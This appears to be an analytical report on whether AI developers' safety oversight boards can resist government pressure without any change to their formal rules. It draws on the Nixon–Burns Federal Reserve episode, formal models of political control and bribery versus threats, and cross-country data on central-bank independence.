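# Independence of governing and safety oversight boards under government pressure

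## What oversight boards do and what independence from government means

A safety oversight board checks an AI developer's safety decisions or chooses the people who make them. At OpenAI, a committee of the nonprofit's board does this work, and at Anthropic, an outside trust elects most of the company's directors. Some government officials have pushed developers to drop safety limits, while others have pushed them to add limits. A board may end up deciding as a government wishes even if its charter, seats and voting rules haven't changed.

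Something like this seems to have happened at the US Federal Reserve in 1971. President Richard Nixon had nominated its chairman, the economist Arthur Burns, who took office in 1970. In *How Richard Nixon Pressured Arthur Burns*, Abrams (2006) traced the two men's dealings through Nixon's recordings of his own conversations. On 10 October 1971 Burns told Nixon that the banks already had plenty of money to lend and that he expected a recovery. Two months later he telephoned Nixon to say that the Fed had cut the discount rate, the rate at which it lends to banks, to 4.5%. He said he had made the cut partly to put the Fed's rate-setting committee on notice that he wanted more aggressive steps. Four days after the call the committee voted unanimously for easier money, though one member had "serious doubts" and the vice chairman had urged great caution. Nixon won re-election in a landslide in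 November 1972. In 1973, as wage and price controls came off, consumer prices rose 9.6%.

The Fed's legal powers did not change during this time. Nixon's aides leaked one plan to enlarge the Fed so that he could appoint the new members and another to give the White House more control over it, but neither became law. This report uses the term "conversion without formal change" for cases like this, in which a body comes to act for the government while its legal powers, seats and voting rules stay the same.

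How does conversion happen when no rule changes, and when can an AI developer's safety board resist it? The second question became a practical one in October 2026, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the company had warned investors of "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its stance on safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 19 November, the day the shares began trading, that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. We can learn little from this promise until we know who would have to keep it and what they would lose by keeping it.

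### Boards that decide, block or advise

A governing board makes decisions for an organization. In an ordinary US corporation, the board selects and oversees the chief executive, and the stockholders elect the directors and may remove or sue them, as Anthropic explained when it introduced its trust in 2023. An oversight board has a narrower power. It can block or delay other people's decisions, or choose the people who make them. An advisory committee can only make recommendations, and if management ignores them, its members can do little more than resign or complain in public.

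A body's name is a poor guide to which of these it is. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) began as an advisory group of directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, who made recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). It now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and it can have a model's release delayed, which makes it an oversight board. OpenAI also has a Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni protested against their dismissal from the company's safety staff in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which addressed all three bodies together as holders of "oversight responsibility for safety".

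The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) have no financial stake in the company. They elect and remove a majority of its board, four of seven directors according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). They also advise the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risk, as CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* noted. They cannot dismiss Amodei, the CEO, themselves. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* noted that they exercise their authority through the directors they elect, so any clash over a particular model would reach them only indirectly.

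Both developers are also public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that precedes a public share sale, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Public benefit status gives directors legal protection for a safety decision that loses money. It does not let the public elect, remove or sue them, and Anthropic said it added the Trust because of that gap.

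### Independence from management, investors and government

People who call a board independent usually mean that it is independent of management or of investors. Neither implies independence from government.

A board is independent of management when executives cannot choose its members, sit on it or control what it learns. OpenAI's 2024 Safety and Security Committee did not meet this standard because Altman was a member. *OpenAI Report Card* states that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on the company's board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) sees a weakness in Anthropic's arrangement too, because the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they vote together. Access to information matters as much as votes. Korbak and his co-signatories wrote that their dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to speak. If staff will not speak,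 a board has to rely on what management chooses to show it.

The Trust is better protected against investors. The trustees hold no equity, and buyers of the new public shares cannot outvote the Trust or the founders, whose special share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. However, in the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

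When the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined the Trust in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) described the trustees as independent of the company's management and investors. That independence does little to protect them from government pressure, because officials' influence does not depend on owning shares. A trustee with no stake in the company may hold a security clearance, run an institute that relies on public grants, or hope for a post in the next administration. Conversely, a board full of executives with large shareholdings may stubbornly defy a ministry if complying would cost them money.

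Governments can also put pressure on a board through investors. If officials cancel a contract and the share price falls, shareholders have a reason to want the dispute settled, whatever they think about safety. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the share sale to put growing pressure on Anthropic's governance structure. This seems to be one plausible way that could happen.

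### Formal and actual independence

Formal independence is the protection from government that a body's statute, charter or contract gives it. For US agencies, Datla and Revesz, in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, looked for features such as protection from removal, a board of several members and a required balance between political parties. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, set out a comparable checklist for European regulators. It includes how long members serve, who can appoint and dismiss them, whether they can be reappointed, who can overturn the regulator's decisions and where its budget comes from.

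Such checklists are an awkward fit for a private board. They count longer terms as a sign of independence, so the Trust would have scored badly in 2023, when its trustees served one-year terms. But the other trustees chose each successor, and no government official had a say. A one-year term is dangerous mainly when whoever renews it might also want something from the board member.

Actual independence is the extent to which a body's decisions follow its mandate and the evidence, regardless of what the government wants. Gilardi and Maggetti call this de facto independence, and they report that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for it among the regulators studied. A board with a strong charter can still obey the government, and some regulators with weak legal protection act quite freely.

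This report treats a board's decision as actually independent if the board would have decided the same way had the government wanted the opposite. The test holds the facts and the law fixed and changes only what the government wants, because a government sometimes wants a model held back for a reason that a board ought to respect, such as intelligence about a planned attack. A board can change its mind because of that intelligence and still pass the test, but it fails if it changes its mind because of who delivered it. A board that refuses whatever officials ask for also fails, because its decisions still depend on what the government wants.

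For Burns, the question is whether he would have cut the rate in December 1971 if Nixon had wanted tight money. Abrams similarly asks whether Burns, without his political tie to Nixon, might have sided with the vice chairman who opposed more easing. Some of the record suggests he might have. In a 1957 book, Burns had warned that even gradual inflation could gather momentum and end in depression, and his tone changed within two months of Nixon's complaints. But unemployment was near 6%, and many reputable economists saw slack in the economy. Burns had also argued for wage and price controls since May 1970, when Nixon and his advisers opposed them, which suggests he did not simply follow Nixon's wishes. Unemployment rose between the October meeting and the December call, so the economic evidence changed at the same time as the political pressure, which makes their effects hard to separate.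 Abrams thinks Burns's motive may never be settled.

Burns may also have needed little pushing. Anticipatory compliance means doing what the government is expected to want before it asks or threatens. In a conversation transcribed in the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Richard Nixon and Arthur F. Burns on 19 March 1971*, months before the rate cuts, Burns told the president that he had come to Washington partly because "I wanted to work with you and to help you". A man who feels that way may supply the policy without a threat. Still, agreeing early is not always compliance. AEI, a Washington think tank, recalls that Ajit Pai, as chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, voluntarily adopted the cost-benefit standards that the White House applied to other agencies. He may have thought them better standards. To distinguish compliance from agreement, we would need to know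 what the official would have done if the government had not wanted the policy.

### The government's levers

- Appointment: filling a vacancy with someone agreeable. Nixon said of Burns that he would not "let him name his people", and never nominated the man Burns apparently wanted for an open seat.
- Removal: dismissing a member, or hinting at it. Removal protection, a rule that members may be dismissed only for stated causes, exists to blunt this lever.
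- Money and contracts: the budget of a public body, or a company's sales to the state.
- Information and clearances: a board that weighs a military or cyber risk may need secret material, and officials decide who sees it.
- Legal threat: investigations, selective enforcement and decisions on employees' visas, all of which Anthropic named to investors as risks, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*.
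- Public attack: Nixon's staff planted a false story that Burns was asking for a large pay rise, when he had in fact suggested a pay cut.
- Seats for people with government ties: the retired general Paul Nakasone joined the SSC in June 2024, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined the Trust in October 2026, belongs to JASON, a group that advises the US government on defence, as UA.News' *Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* reported.

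No US official appoints or dismisses an Anthropic trustee, so appointment and removal, which dominate the literature on public agencies, have little direct force here. The other forms of pressure work about as well on a private company as on a public body, and contracts perhaps work better. The last item on the list, a member's ties to government, is the hardest to interpret. A former general or central banker understands how officials apply pressure and may be less easily frightened by it, but may also share the officials' outlook or want to keep their goodwill. Such ties are a reason to examine how a member votes, but they don't show whether government influenced the vote.

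### Orders, regulations and informal pressure

How a board can respond to a government depends on the instrument the government uses. A lawful order is a command to a named party under a power granted by law, and the party can challenge it in court. A regulation binds every firm of a given kind. For example, any company that sells shares to the US public must file a registration statement, whatever officials think of the company. Informal pressure consists of threats, favours or public attacks by officials, without a legal order. Nixon's telephone calls were informal pressure, so Burns had no order to appeal.

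The categories overlap. Officials can mention a formal power in an informal conversation, and the mention alone may be enough to exert pressure. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of certain government work, after months of argument over what the military could do with the company's models. Informal practice can also become a formal rule. AEI argued that President Trump's executive order telling independent agencies to align their priorities with his administration's could be seen as formalising what was already happening.

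A board can obey a lawful order without losing its independence. Suppose a safety committee finds a model too dangerous to release and records that finding, but the company releases the model because a valid order requires it. The committee has still exercised independent judgement, even though it was overruled. It would lose that independence if it rewrote the finding to make the order look harmless. Official pressure also does not always weaken a board. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general required the Foundation to add a director who did not also sit on the company's board. The AI safety researcher Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026).

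### What each kind of evidence can show

We can't observe what would have happened in December 1971 under a president who wanted tight money, so all the evidence on actual independence is indirect. Formal theory can show that a mechanism is coherent and which assumptions it needs. For example, it can show that members who want reappointment will give in to the government without hearing a threat. Data are needed to find out how often those assumptions hold.

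Statistical studies can compare many bodies at once, but they depend on proxies for independence. Hanretty and Koop (2013), in *Shall the law set them free?*, studied regulators' independence through the appointment of their chief executives. Gilardi and Maggetti counted contacts with politicians and moves between agency and political jobs, and they acknowledge that the scoring of formal independence is partly arbitrary. Averages can also hide political influence that occurs only under certain conditions. Abrams reports that most studies of the Fed before presidential elections found no politically timed easing, but his own work with Plamen Iossifov found it when the president and the Fed chairman belonged to the same party.

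Case histories record the order of events and sometimes the words spoken, which averages leave out. But the sample is skewed toward cases that left evidence. We know about Burns because Nixon taped his own conversations, and a government that gets its way through hints leaves much less for historians to find.

Governing documents establish who may elect or remove directors and who may block decisions, but they don't show whether anyone will risk using those powers. Some of these documents are also private. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the agreement governing the company's Trust is not public. Court records contain letters and sworn statements that neither side would have published, but they cover only disputes that a company chose to fight, so they leave out boards that complied in advance.

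Observed conduct is the closest measure of actual independence, but it is easy to misread. When a developer pauses a model that officials also wanted paused, the announcement would look the same whether the developer acted from conviction or fear. The informative decisions are those a board made against a government's known wishes, or kept to after those wishes changed.

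## Theory: how a board can be steered without changing its rules

When a board does what it expects the government to want, no official has to threaten or overrule it, and its record looks like that of a board working normally under its own rules. Several formal models explain how far this kind of control can go and what the government gives up to get it.

### Anticipated reactions

The political scientist Carl Friedrich thought that Parliament and the public could influence officials without acting, because officials anticipated their reactions. Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, was once asked how much public opinion influenced British foreign policy. He could think of only one case, a dispute over Venezuela, in which the public had forced the Office to change course. Friedrich thought that counting such cases missed the influence of anticipated reactions.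 Officials discussed almost every day how Parliament and the public would react to one step or another, and because they usually guessed right, they seldom had to reverse themselves. Parliament influenced the foreign secretary, Lord Grey, in this way before the First World War. He hesitated to make Britain's position clear because he believed the cabinet would have to resign if it announced that it would fight Germany.

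Friedrich argued that if we can trace even one reversed decision to a person or group, that person or group probably also influences many decisions that nobody reversed. He called this the rule of anticipated reactions and later gave it a chapter in *Man and His Government*.

Calvert, McCubbins and Weingast (1989), in *A Theory of Political Control and Agency Discretion*, modeled a similar idea as a game among legislators, a chief executive and the officials who carry out policy. The politicians delegate a decision, an official makes it, and the politicians then have a chance to correct it. In the simplest version, only the officials actively make policy, yet the policy depends entirely on what the elected politicians want.

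We can see why by reasoning backwards from the last step. Suppose a government wants an AI model released now and a safety board would prefer to hold it for six months. The government can overrule the board, but it would consider the resulting press coverage as bad as a two-month delay. It will therefore tolerate any delay shorter than two months and overrule anything longer. A board that knows this will hold the model for just under two months. The government then has no reason to intervene, and outsiders see a board that set its own date. If overruling the board had no downside for the government, the board would release the model at once, and outsiders would still see no conflict.

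Calvert and colleagues distinguish between authority and discretion. In the illustration, the board has all the authority over the release date, because nobody else sets it, but its discretion amounts to two months. Legal protection can widen that discretion by making it harder to correct the board, but it only affects the methods of correction it covers. Rubin (2012) points out in *Hyperdepoliticization* that Congress can amend an agency's statute, adjust its budget, hold hearings and contact its staff just as easily whether or not the agency is formally independent.

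### Compliance and agreement look alike

In 1982 Weingast and Moran argued in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* that Congress can control US regulatory agencies well while rarely holding oversight hearings and hardly looking at their budgets. Hearings take time and effort, and if the "club behind the door" is frightening enough, Congress hardly ever has to use it. Many observers in the 1970s had taken the lack of hearings and budget scrutiny as evidence that the agencies did as they pleased.

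Weingast and Moran proposed to tell the two theories apart by watching what happens when the overseers change. They studied the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The FTC had spent a decade bringing aggressive consumer cases, while consumer activists led the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it. After the 1976 election, only two of the subcommittee's six members had served on it before. The subcommittee's average rating from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group that rates legislators on their votes, fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, while the whole Senate's average fell only from 46 to 38. In 1979 the Senate held hostile hearings, and over the next two years Congress halted several of the FTC's most controversial projects. Weingast and Moran concluded that the agency had been following its overseers all along and could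 not change course quickly enough when they changed. In data from 1964 to 1976, they also found that the FTC's mix of cases changed with the subcommittee's ratings.

This evidence has problems. adambrown.info's *Weingast and Moran*, a set of reading notes, records serious flaws in the statistics, which Weingast and Moran later redid with Calvert. The clash of 1979 also suggests that the FTC and the subcommittee had earlier been in harmony partly because they agreed. The FTC's chairman, Michael Pertschuk, had been chief of staff of the Senate committee that wrote much of the consumer legislation. He seems to have believed in the policy rather than only wanting to please the subcommittee, since he didn't change direction when it did.

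adambrown.info's *Moe* summarises a more general objection by the political scientist Terry Moe. Theories like this one assume that politicians control an agency and then illustrate how they might do so, which shows only that control is possible. Legislators may also see an agency drift from their wishes and leave it alone because no voter cares. A government might likewise have every means of punishing a safety board but no interest in what it decides.

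So a quiet board may be obedient, may agree with the government, or may simply be of no interest to it.

### Why a threat is cheaper than a bribe

Colombian drug cartels offered judges and officials a choice between *plata* (silver, meaning a bribe) and *plomo* (lead, meaning a bullet). *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models such offers and includes lawsuits and smear campaigns as punishments alongside violence.

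In the model, an official earns a wage *w*. A pressure group that wants a favour from him offers a bribe *b* if he grants it and threatens a punishment *p* if he refuses. Apart from the bribe, granting the favour leaves him worse off by *c*, which covers his guilt, the trouble of keeping the deal secret and the risk that someone finds out. He gives in if *w* + *b* − *c* is at least *w* − *p*, which simplifies to *b* + *p* being at least *c*, so each extra unit of threatened punishment reduces the bribe the group needs to offer by one unit.

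Threats also have the advantage that the group carries them out only when an official refuses, whereas it pays a bribe every time one accepts. Dal Bó and colleagues assume that some share of officials will always refuse, perhaps because they are incorruptible or are being watched. The smaller that share, the less often the group has to punish anyone, and the more it relies on threats.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *c* is 10, four in five officials are open to a deal, and a bribe or punishment costs the group the square of its size. With bribes alone, the group must offer 10, which costs it 100, so it will seek only favours worth at least 100. With both instruments, its cheapest choice is a threat of 8 and a bribe of 2. The bribe costs 4. The punishment costs 64, but the group inflicts it only once for every four officials who accept, which adds 16 per favour. The group will now seek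 any favour worth at least 20. More officials come under pressure, and the bribes an investigator might find are smaller.

Dal Bó and colleagues describe a real campaign in which threats were effective. In June 2002 the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla group, demanded that 463 mayors resign. Two months later, two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned.

Threats also affect who is willing to serve. An official under pressure ends up with *w* − *p* whether he gives in or refuses, because the group offers a bribe just large enough to get his consent. People who could earn more than that elsewhere do not apply. Bribes alone do not have this effect, because they make up for the cost of the favour and leave the official with his full wage. In the model, honest and corruptible officials lose the same amount, so threats drive away people with good alternatives, whether or not they are honest. On a safety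 board, these may also be the people most able to refuse, because someone with another career has less to fear from losing the seat.

One possible remedy is to pay officials more. Pulejo and Querubín (2023), in *Plata y Plomo*, found that better-paid politicians were more likely to prevent corruption in public contracts, but that criminal groups turned to violence against them instead. The paper attributes the improvement to changed behaviour by people in office and finds little sign that higher pay attracted better candidates.

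Immunity from prosecution is another possible protection. It shields corrupt officials from true charges, but when threats are possible it also shields honest officials from false ones. Models that include only bribes leave out this benefit, so immunity looks like a mistake in them. Dal Bó and colleagues find that immunity reduces capture where courts are bad at telling true charges from false ones and increases it where courts are good at it. In 2002 Mario Blejer, the president of Argentina's central bank, asked for legal immunity partly because he was struggling to recruit directors, and he resigned when Congress refused. A company can't grant its trustees immunity, but it can promise to pay their legal costs, which would weaken the threat of a lawsuit.

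The pressure group in this model is private. A government already employs investigators and signs contracts, so it can easily threaten to use them against someone, but it may have to defend its conduct in court and before voters. The cost *c* may also be much lower when the request comes from an elected government. A trustee who would never do a favour for a cartel may sincerely think she ought to defer to a president, in which case officials need hardly any threat.

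### Why the government's expected tenure matters

A threat is weaker if the people making it may soon lose office. Helmke's *The Logic of Strategic Defection* (2002) studies how this affects judges without real job security. Argentina's constitution gave Supreme Court justices their seats for life, but new rulers replaced them anyway. The military replaced the whole court after its 1976 coup, and Raúl Alfonsín's elected government replaced it again in 1983. In 1990 Carlos Menem packed the court, which let him appoint six of its nine justices.

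In Helmke's model, a government appoints judges, who then rule on its policies. Chance then determines whether that government survives, and whoever holds power afterwards decides whether to punish the judges for their rulings. A judge is therefore safest supporting the government while it looks secure, but safer ruling against it once it looks likely to lose power to opponents who dislike its policies. Helmke calls this switch strategic defection. Judges have no reason to defect if the next government will want much the same things as the present one.

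Helmke tested the idea on 7,562 individual votes by Argentine justices between 1976 and 1995. Up to 1980, the justices voted against the military government 36% of the time on average. This share rose to 48% in 1982 and 46% in 1983, as the regime fell apart. Under Alfonsín, it rose from about 37% to 47% in his last two years. It fell to roughly 25% in the last two years of Menem's first term, when he was popular and heading for re-election. The change was sharpest in habeas corpus cases, many of them about people whom the military had detained or "disappeared". Votes against the government in these cases went from none of 11 in 1981 to 69% of 39 in 1982.

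New appointments don't explain the change under the military, because the four justices who served both before and during the regime's last two years changed their votes too. The result for Alfonsín is weaker, because the effect of timing lost statistical significance when Helmke controlled for each type of case separately, and regained it only when she combined several types into one group. She also grants that Menem's justices may have supported him sincerely. *Judicial independence in unstable environments, Argentina 1935-1998* (2002), which covers a much longer period, found that justices were less likely to vote against a president who had stronger control of the legislature. This fits the general picture, since such a president can punish judges more easily.

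Judges who defect from a falling government are still not independent, because they are adjusting to the next one. Helmke writes that when the sitting government is secure, a court without security of tenure is "completely captured". A board's refusal is therefore stronger evidence of independence when it comes early in a strong government's time in office than when it comes at the end of a weak government's.

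It is unclear how well the argument applies to AI developers. Helmke's *Courts under Constraints* (2004) limits strategic defection to settings in which the main threat comes from incoming rulers. An incoming US president can't replace a private company's trustees, and for now most of the pressure comes from whoever is in office. But a new administration could investigate the company or cancel its contracts. If trustees expect the next administration to ask who approved a dangerous model, they have a reason to resist the present one.

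### An illustration with five members

This example uses invented numbers to show how these mechanisms work on a board that votes. Each of its five members has a breaking point, the highest level of expected harm, personal or institutional, at which that member will still refuse the government. The breaking points are 1, 2, 4, 6 and 9. All five members think a model is unsafe, and officials want it released. Release needs three approvals, so blocking it takes three refusals.

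If refusing has an expected cost of 3, the members at 1 and 2 give in, the other three refuse, and the model stays unreleased. Once the cost rises above 4, the member at 4 also gives in, and the two who still refuse, at 6 and 9, are too few to block the release. The board's breaking point is therefore that of its third-toughest member, and it would still be 4 if the toughest member's were 900.

Threats change how much members expect to lose by refusing. While that expected loss rises from just above 2 to 4, no member changes their vote, and the threats seem to have no effect. Once it goes slightly above 4, the board does what the officials want. We therefore can't tell from a board's record of resisting pressure how close it came to giving in.

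The expected penalty for refusing also depends on whether the government will last. Suppose the present government would impose a penalty of 6 on anyone who refuses, and its opponents, if they took power, would impose a penalty of 6 on anyone who gave in. If the government has a 90% chance of surviving, the expected penalty is 5.4 for refusing and 0.6 for giving in. The difference is 4.8, and the board gives in. If the chance of survival falls to 80%, the difference falls to 3.6, and the same board refuses.

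Appointments change the breaking points. If someone with a breaking point of 0 replaces the member at 9, the board holds only up to a pressure of 2. Replacing the member at 6 or the member at 4 would have the same effect, so the officials don't need to work out who is pivotal. Replacing the member at 1 or 2 would gain them nothing.

They also have a reason to wait for a seat to fall vacant. *Removal as Political Question* argues that US presidents control agencies more through appointments than through dismissals, partly because dismissing people can reduce a president's public support. But appointments give imprecise control. Helmke notes that politicians may not foresee the questions a court will face, and that judges may turn out differently than expected.

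The voting rule determines which member's resistance to pressure decides the outcome. If release needs four approvals on a five-member board, two refusals block it, so the board can withstand only as much pressure as its second most resistant member.

| Breaking points | Limit if three must refuse | Limit if two must refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 6, 9 | 4 | 6 |
| 0, 1, 2, 4, 6 (the member at 9 replaced) | 2 | 4 |

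If the board requires four approvals, it is as strong after losing its toughest member as it was with that member when it required three.

However, the four-approval rule helps only against pressure to release a model. Suppose the original five members think a model is safe and officials want it held back. Release now requires four members to withstand the pressure, so the board gives in once the cost rises above 2. Under the three-approval rule, it would have held out until the cost rose above 4. A company might still prefer the four-approval rule, because it can release a wrongly delayed model later but may not be able to recall a dangerous one.

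The outcome also depends on what happens if the board does nothing. In the example so far, the default is no release without the board's approval. If a model instead goes out unless three members vote to stop it, the result is the same as requiring three approvals, as long as all five members vote. But if the member at 9 leaves and the seat stays empty, three of the remaining four must vote to stop the release, so the limit falls from 4 to 2. If release had needed three approvals, two refusals would block it, and the limit would have stayed at 4. A frightened member who abstains has the same effect as an empty seat. When the default is no release, an abstention still counts against the officials who want the model out.

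So far, each member has refused or given in without considering whether their vote would change the outcome. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider who can reward decisive votes differently from other votes can manipulate a committee's decisions at no cost. In the example, officials could promise each member an enormous favour if their approval is decisive and a trivial one if it is not. A member who expects the others to approve has no reason to refuse, because refusing would not change the outcome. A member who thinks their vote might be decisive has the enormous favour as a reason to approve. All five therefore approve, no single vote is decisive, and the officials owe only the trivial favours.

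The trick would fail if release needed all five approvals, since every vote would then be decisive. It would also be harder if officials couldn't find out how each member voted.

### What to expect in the evidence

If these models are roughly right, we should find few threats where government control is strongest. Open conflicts should be more common when a board and a government have misjudged each other, or when the government has recently changed its mind. A quietly compliant board would tend to change its decisions soon after the government's wishes change, without new evidence about the risks or any recorded request.

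Replacing one member may change every important decision on a closely divided board, but it may change nothing if a comfortable majority favors refusing the government. Vote counts don't always show how divided a board is, because members who expect to lose have little reason to refuse and face the consequences. In December 1971, for example, the Fed committee voted unanimously even though at least one member had doubts.

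A default of no release should help a board most when seats are empty or members are afraid to vote. The same default should also make a board give in more easily when a government wants to block a release. If a board repeatedly refused a secure government despite serious consequences, even after gaining members friendly to that government, this would be evidence against the theoretical models, or at least evidence that its members could withstand much more pressure than officials had assumed.

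### What the models leave out

None of the models explains where a breaking point comes from. Dal Bó and colleagues include a moral cost and a share of officials who always refuse, but treat both as fixed. In practice, professional norms can make some requests unthinkable, and pressure can change those norms. A scientist who would never falsify a risk assessment may still agree to describe the same risk in milder words, and after a few years the milder words may be normal. Threats can also make people stubborn, which would raise their breaking points.

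The models also treat members' opinions as fixed, but officials can change them by sharing secret intelligence, flattering members or spending a lot of time with them. Officials don't need to bribe or threaten a board member who is as eager to help the president as Burns was.

Reputation can work for or against the government. Dal Bó and colleagues acknowledge that a public attack may backfire by making the target look honest. Helmke suggests that judges who care about their standing among lawyers can be expected to rule in ways lawyers respect, whoever is in power. She proposes looking at cases where the legal profession and the incoming government want different things. For a safety board, comparable cases would be those where AI researchers and the government disagree about a model.

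Appointees also depend on the people who work for them. Gailmard (2023) argues that a president's appointed managers may concede more to career staff than the president would like, because they need the staff's cooperation. A government-friendly member of a safety committee similarly relies on the developer's safety researchers to explain the test results, and may adopt some of their views.

The five-member example also ignores loyalty among colleagues. Suppose that each colleague who refuses raises every other member's breaking point by 1, and that refusing carries an expected loss of 5. The members at 6 and 9 refuse on their own. Their support raises the member at 4 to 6, so that member refuses too. With three colleagues refusing, the member at 2 reaches 5 and also refuses, which raises the member at 1 to 5. The whole board then refuses, although it would have given in if each member had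 acted alone. But if the newcomer at 0 has replaced the member at 9, only the members at 6 and 4 refuse, and the board gives in.

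## Statistics: legal protection compared with independence in practice

Researchers need to compare many similar bodies with different laws to find out how often boards give in to government pressure while their rules stay the same, and how much a good statute protects them. Central banks are the obvious choice because nearly every country has one, each works under a written charter, and the inflation rate is a rough record of what the bank did.

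### Scoring the law

*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) scored the central bank laws of up to 72 countries, 21 industrial and 51 developing, in four periods between 1950 and 1989. It deliberately scored only the text of the laws, not how governments applied them. It rated each of 16 provisions from 0 to 1, with higher scores for those that gave the bank more freedom to keep prices stable.

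Limits on lending to the government make up half the score, because a government that can borrow freely from its central bank can pay its bills with new money. Rules about the governor's appointment, dismissal, term and other jobs make up 20%. The bank's say over policy and the priority its charter gives to stable prices make up 15% each.

Argentina in the 1980s shows how the index works. Its law gave the governor a four-year term (0.25) and let the cabinet choose him (0.25). It allowed dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.83) and barred him from other government posts (1.00). These four scores average 0.58. The bank could advise on policy but lost any dispute with the government, so it scored 0.08 for policy. It scored 0.40 for its objectives, and its lending limits averaged 0.42. The weighted total is therefore 0.20 × 0.58 + 0.15 × 0.08 + 0.15 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.42, or about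 0.40.

Argentina's central bank scored higher than the Bank of England (0.27) and not far below the Federal Reserve (0.48). Central banks in poorer countries generally had about as much legal protection as those in richer ones, with a median score of 0.33 in one group and 0.34 in the other.

### Governors who leave early

Cukierman and colleagues measured actual independence by counting how often each central bank changed its governor. A government that replaces governors often can keep choosing compliant people, and it may be firing those who resist. Elections usually come at least four years apart, so a governor who lasts less than four or five years will often leave before the government does. Cukierman and colleagues therefore expected independence to fall seriously once a bank averaged more than about 0.20 to 0.25 changes a year.

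Argentina changed its central bank governor an average of 0.93 times a year from 1950 to 1989, so a typical governor served about 13 months of a four-year term. Governors traditionally offered to resign whenever the government, or even just the finance minister, changed. Argentina's legal protection against removal was among the stronger ones in the sample, but it did not prevent these customary resignations.

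More than half of the developing countries averaged more than 0.20 changes of governor a year over the four decades, but no industrial country did. The length of the governor's legal term explained only about 7% of the variation in turnover. Across countries, the correlation between the legal index and turnover was close to zero.

| Country, 1980s | Legal score | Changes of governor per year | Average annual inflation |
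|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 0.69 | 0.10 | 3% |
| Peru | 0.43 | 0.30 | 108% |
| Argentina | 0.40 | 1.00 | 143% |
| Japan | 0.18 | 0.30 | 3% |
| Morocco | 0.14 | 0.20 | 7% |

The inflation figures here are logarithmic, so the highest rates look smaller than they were. Argentina's 143% means prices roughly quadrupled every year.

Cukierman and colleagues tested which measure was associated with low inflation. In industrial countries, a rise in the legal index from 0.2 to 0.7 was associated with inflation about three percentage points lower. In developing countries, the legal index had no detectable relationship with inflation, but governor turnover had a strong one. An increase from two new governors per decade to seven was associated with a rise in inflation from, for example, 11% to about 32%.

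Legal protection matters in industrial countries and not in the others, Cukierman and colleagues suggest, because industrial countries have a stronger general norm of obeying the law. Central bank laws also leave many situations uncovered, and where tradition doesn't settle them, the stronger side does. High inflation may also weaken a central bank in disputes with the treasury, because the public partly blames the bank for it. In the data, decades with many changes of governor tended to come before decades of high inflation, but also to follow them, so some of the link between turnover and inflation may come from inflation causing turnover. Cukierman and colleagues tried to correct for this by using values from the previous decade, and the link remained.

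A more basic weakness of turnover as a measure of independence is that a governor who never disagrees with the government may keep the job for decades. Cukierman and colleagues think this probably explains some of the lowest turnover rates in their sample, such as those of Iceland, Norway and the United Kingdom. A government may also prefer a governor with a reputation for independence because it can use that reputation up, and they give Arthur Burns as an example.

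Inflation isn't a reliable measure of independence either. Japan had a low legal score and little inflation, apparently because its Ministry of Finance disliked inflation and had great influence over the central bank. A bank that followed the ministry would have had the same inflation record as an independent one.

All these data end in 1989, and many countries have since rewritten their laws. Romelli, in *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design*, extended the legal scoring to 154 countries between 1972 and 2017 and found a general move towards more independence. Some evidence also suggests that the laws work better outside rich democracies than the 1992 results imply. *Central banks face threats to their independence*, an article in The Conversation by researchers who study these laws, argues that legal protection has helped to lower inflation and restrict lending to the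 government even in authoritarian countries, though it acknowledges that politicians sometimes break the law and fire central bankers. Statutes seem to help on average, but their wording seems to be a poor guide to how any one bank will behave.

### How often governments apply pressure

Turnover doesn't capture cases where a governor gives in to pressure and stays in office. For *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, Binder (2021) read country reports on 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018 and recorded for each quarter whether a bank was reportedly under political pressure and whether it was giving in or resisting.

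About 10% of the central banks reportedly faced pressure in an average year, often including those with strong legal independence. Pressure was more likely where the executive was left-wing or nationalist, where elections were uncompetitive, or where few other institutions could check the government. It was associated with higher and more persistent inflation.

Legal independence doesn't stop politicians from pressuring central banks, but it may help the banks resist. A strong law might increase reported pressure, because a government that can give its central bank orders doesn't need to attack it in the newspapers.

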